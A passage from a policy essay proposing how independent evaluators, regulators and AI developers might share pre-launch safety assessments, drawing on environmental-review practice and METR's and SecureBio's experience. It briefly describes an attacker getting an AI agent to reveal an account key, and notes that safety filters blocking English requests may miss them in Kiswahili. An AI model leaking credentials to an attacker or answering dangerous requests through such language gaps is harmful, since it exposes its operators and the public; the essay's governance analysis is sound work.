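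| Biosecurity evaluator | Has the same access within its field; receives written answers; publishes its own report; refers disputes; has a legal safe harbour | Shows competence and good security; discloses conflicts; keeps secrets; reports its methods, uncertainty and any gaps in access |
| Regulator | Chooses evaluators; attaches conditions or delays a launch by up to 20 business days | Publishes its criteria and reasons; decides within five business days |

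The developer may redact the wording of a trade secret but not a bad score. SecureBio already lets developers identify confidential business information before publication, but gives them no authority to hide poor performance. If SecureBio redacts anything, it says whether the missing material affects its conclusions. It also publishes corrections. A cooperating body would need to do the same, because an error in its report could delay a launch.

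The evaluator spends four weeks trying to extract instructions for making pathogens, which would normally break the developer's terms of use. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) says that researchers who probe models can lose their access or face legal threats, and cites a 2024 paper by Longpre and colleagues that called for a safe harbour for evaluators.

In the example, the safe harbour stops the developer from suing the evaluator, closing its accounts or cancelling its other contracts because of work within the agreed scope. It also covers the dissent. The evaluator would lose this protection if it deliberately misused the model or leaked a secret, but not if it made an honest mistake in its statistics.

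The developer could promise all this in a contract, but that wouldn't bind a prosecutor who thought the tests broke a law on computer misuse. The safe harbour therefore has to be in the statute. Researchers outside the assessment may need it more than the evaluator does, because they have no contract. A biologist whom the regulator turned down in week 2 should still be able to test the public product after launch and publish what she finds.

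### Where environmental review is a poor guide

The lead developer judges its own product, so it is more like a project sponsor drafting its own impact statement under section 107 than like a lead agency. But the imaginary regulator does much less than the public agency responsible for such a draft. It rules only on disputes that a cooperating body refers to it, because checking every chapter of every assessment within a few weeks would require a very large staff. If the developer and both cooperating bodies miss a problem, the regulator will probably miss it too.

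One advantage of leaving responsibility with the developer is that the developer cannot point to a regulator's signature on the assessment after an accident. In the example, only the developer has said that the model is safe.

Many cooperating agencies can also refuse a permit, but the biosecurity evaluator, like most AI evaluators, has no such power. Its right to refer a dispute partly makes up for this if the regulator is willing to act.

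An agency has up to two years to complete an impact statement, roughly ten times as long as the developer has here. A wildlife agency can usually make up a lost week, but an evaluator that loses a week of access loses a quarter of its testing time. Many steps in the example therefore have a default outcome. For instance, the launch date moves automatically when access is late.

A dam also stays much the same after the agency approves it, while a developer may update a model every few weeks. Buhl and colleagues' sample safety case deals with this by allowing for a certain amount of improvement after launch, from better prompting and further training, and requiring a new safety case when the improvement exceeds that allowance. The cooperating bodies could return at the same point. But a model is much easier to withdraw than a dam, provided the developer hasn't released the weights, so the regulator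 can let some doubtful launches go ahead with restrictions.

The other big difference is judicial review. Opponents of a pipeline can ask a judge whether the lead agency's decision was reasonable. A private company's safety assessment isn't a government decision, so a judge would have no similar reason to review it unless the statute said so. The developer could probably challenge an order delaying its launch, but the evaluator might have no way to challenge a decision that wrongly let the launch proceed, which would tend to make the regulator lenient.

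### Delay, leaks, capture and scarce evaluators

A developer could reasonably complain that ten weeks is a long time in this industry, especially if a foreign competitor doesn't have to wait. But the developer would spend most of those weeks testing the model anyway. The comments, answers and decision take three weeks, and the developer can prepare its launch during that time. The rule could also exempt minor updates and let urgent security fixes go out immediately, with a review afterwards. It would still burden a company that launches a new flagship every three months, which would almost always have an assessment under way.

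The objection about leaks is easier to judge now that METR (2026) has described its two security incidents in detail. In March, a METR researcher ran AI agents on a personal server, behind a login page that a bug had silently disabled. An attacker got one of the agents to reveal its key to METR's account for public models, and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR was slow to notice because its evaluations normally use enormous numbers of tokens, and because the model's developer had donated the credits, so METR received no bill that could have alerted it.

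In May, attackers who may have been looking for frontier models probed METR's public systems. METR had accidentally put some sensitive model data in a database that outsiders could reach by exploiting a bug. An independent security researcher reported the bug, and METR found no sign that the attackers had discovered it.

The March researcher had no access to sensitive material, so the attacker couldn't get any either. METR deliberately limits access this way. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that only the people evaluating an unreleased model can see its outputs, and that everyone uses a codename for it, such as "playful-panda". New staff practise deflecting awkward questions, and learn, for instance, that saying METR doesn't have access to a model can itself reveal information.

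The May incident shows that good rules don't prevent every mistake, so a cooperating-body rule should include other safeguards. The evaluator in the example could run its most dangerous tests on the developer's computers, with logging switched off so that the developer can't collect the questions. It would also have to report any suspected breach to the developer and the regulator within a day. METR has since hired a security lead and separated its public systems from its internal ones, but a smaller evaluator would struggle to afford this without help.

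Capture is possible even if nobody is dishonest. Selbst warned in 2021 that private assessors would depend on the industry for income and would need a reputation for being friendly to companies. In the example, the regulator chooses the evaluator, which removes the most obvious reason to please the developer. But a regulator that wants to avoid conflict could keep choosing lenient evaluators. Mengesha proposes an independent technical panel with rotating members for his registry, and a similar panel could choose evaluators here. The regulator could also publish how often each evaluator dissented and whether it later turned out to be right.

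Finally, there may not be enough evaluators. Buhl and colleagues list the capacity to review safety cases as one of the main things developers and regulators still have to build, but the number of people needed is fairly small. Suppose five developers each release four flagship models a year, and each release needs three biosecurity specialists for the eight weeks from scope to decision. That comes to 480 person-weeks a year, or about 11 full-time specialists. Four areas of risk would need about 43.

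Few people can do this work, so even 43 would be hard to find. Launches also cluster, and if all five developers launched in the same ten weeks, the biology tests alone would need 15 specialists at once. The regulator could then ask a developer to wait or accept a narrower assessment with a clear statement of what nobody tested. A narrower assessment seems better if the model is a modest improvement on an earlier one, and a delay if the improvement is large.

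### Who pays, and who is left out

At $500,000 a person, 43 specialists would cost about $21 million a year, not including the cost of compute. That is less than a third of the roughly $71 million in commitments METR raised in six months. METR's *Updates* says the money will pay for work on autonomous capabilities, monitoring systems and AI incidents, among other things. It doesn't mention biological weapons, which aren't METR's speciality. Donors can make an evaluator independent of AI companies, but they also influence which risks get a well-funded evaluator.

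METR, which gets access and tokens from AI companies, promises to disclose any conflict of interest that it can't remove. SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment, takes no money from others, and reports the funding either way. Both approaches are honest, but a cooperating body with a legal role shouldn't have to depend on gifts or on the developer's goodwill.

A levy on covered developers would be fairer. The regulator would collect it and pay evaluators a fixed rate, whatever they found. Cities sometimes do something similar. According to Data & Society, when a company proposed a large development in Menlo Park, California, in 2016, city planners commissioned a consultancy to estimate its effect on the city's budget. The consultancy worked for the city, so it had no need to please the company.

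Who can take part will depend on more than money. Adan and colleagues studied 12 African evaluation projects and three joint testing exercises by an international network of government AI institutes. In a 2025 exercise, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. The institutes that led each exercise ran the models, and there is no record that the Kenyan researchers ran any. In the African projects, evaluators who designed their own tests but didn't control the computers and model access were at most partly independent.

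The example rule could make this worse. Its security requirements favour organisations that can afford dedicated staff and outside consultants. Adan and colleagues cite a UN figure that only 5% of Africa's AI specialists have adequate computing power. The regulator could spend part of the levy on secure computers for smaller evaluators to use, and could admit these evaluators for particular questions instead of a whole field.

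Giving a Kenyan team its own access to the model would be fairer and would also improve the assessment. All 50 of the evaluator's requests might have been in English, and a filter that blocks a question in English may miss it in Kiswahili. Without access, the team could still translate the requests and send them to the evaluator, but if the model gave a strange answer, the team couldn't find out whether the filter had failed or the translation was poor.
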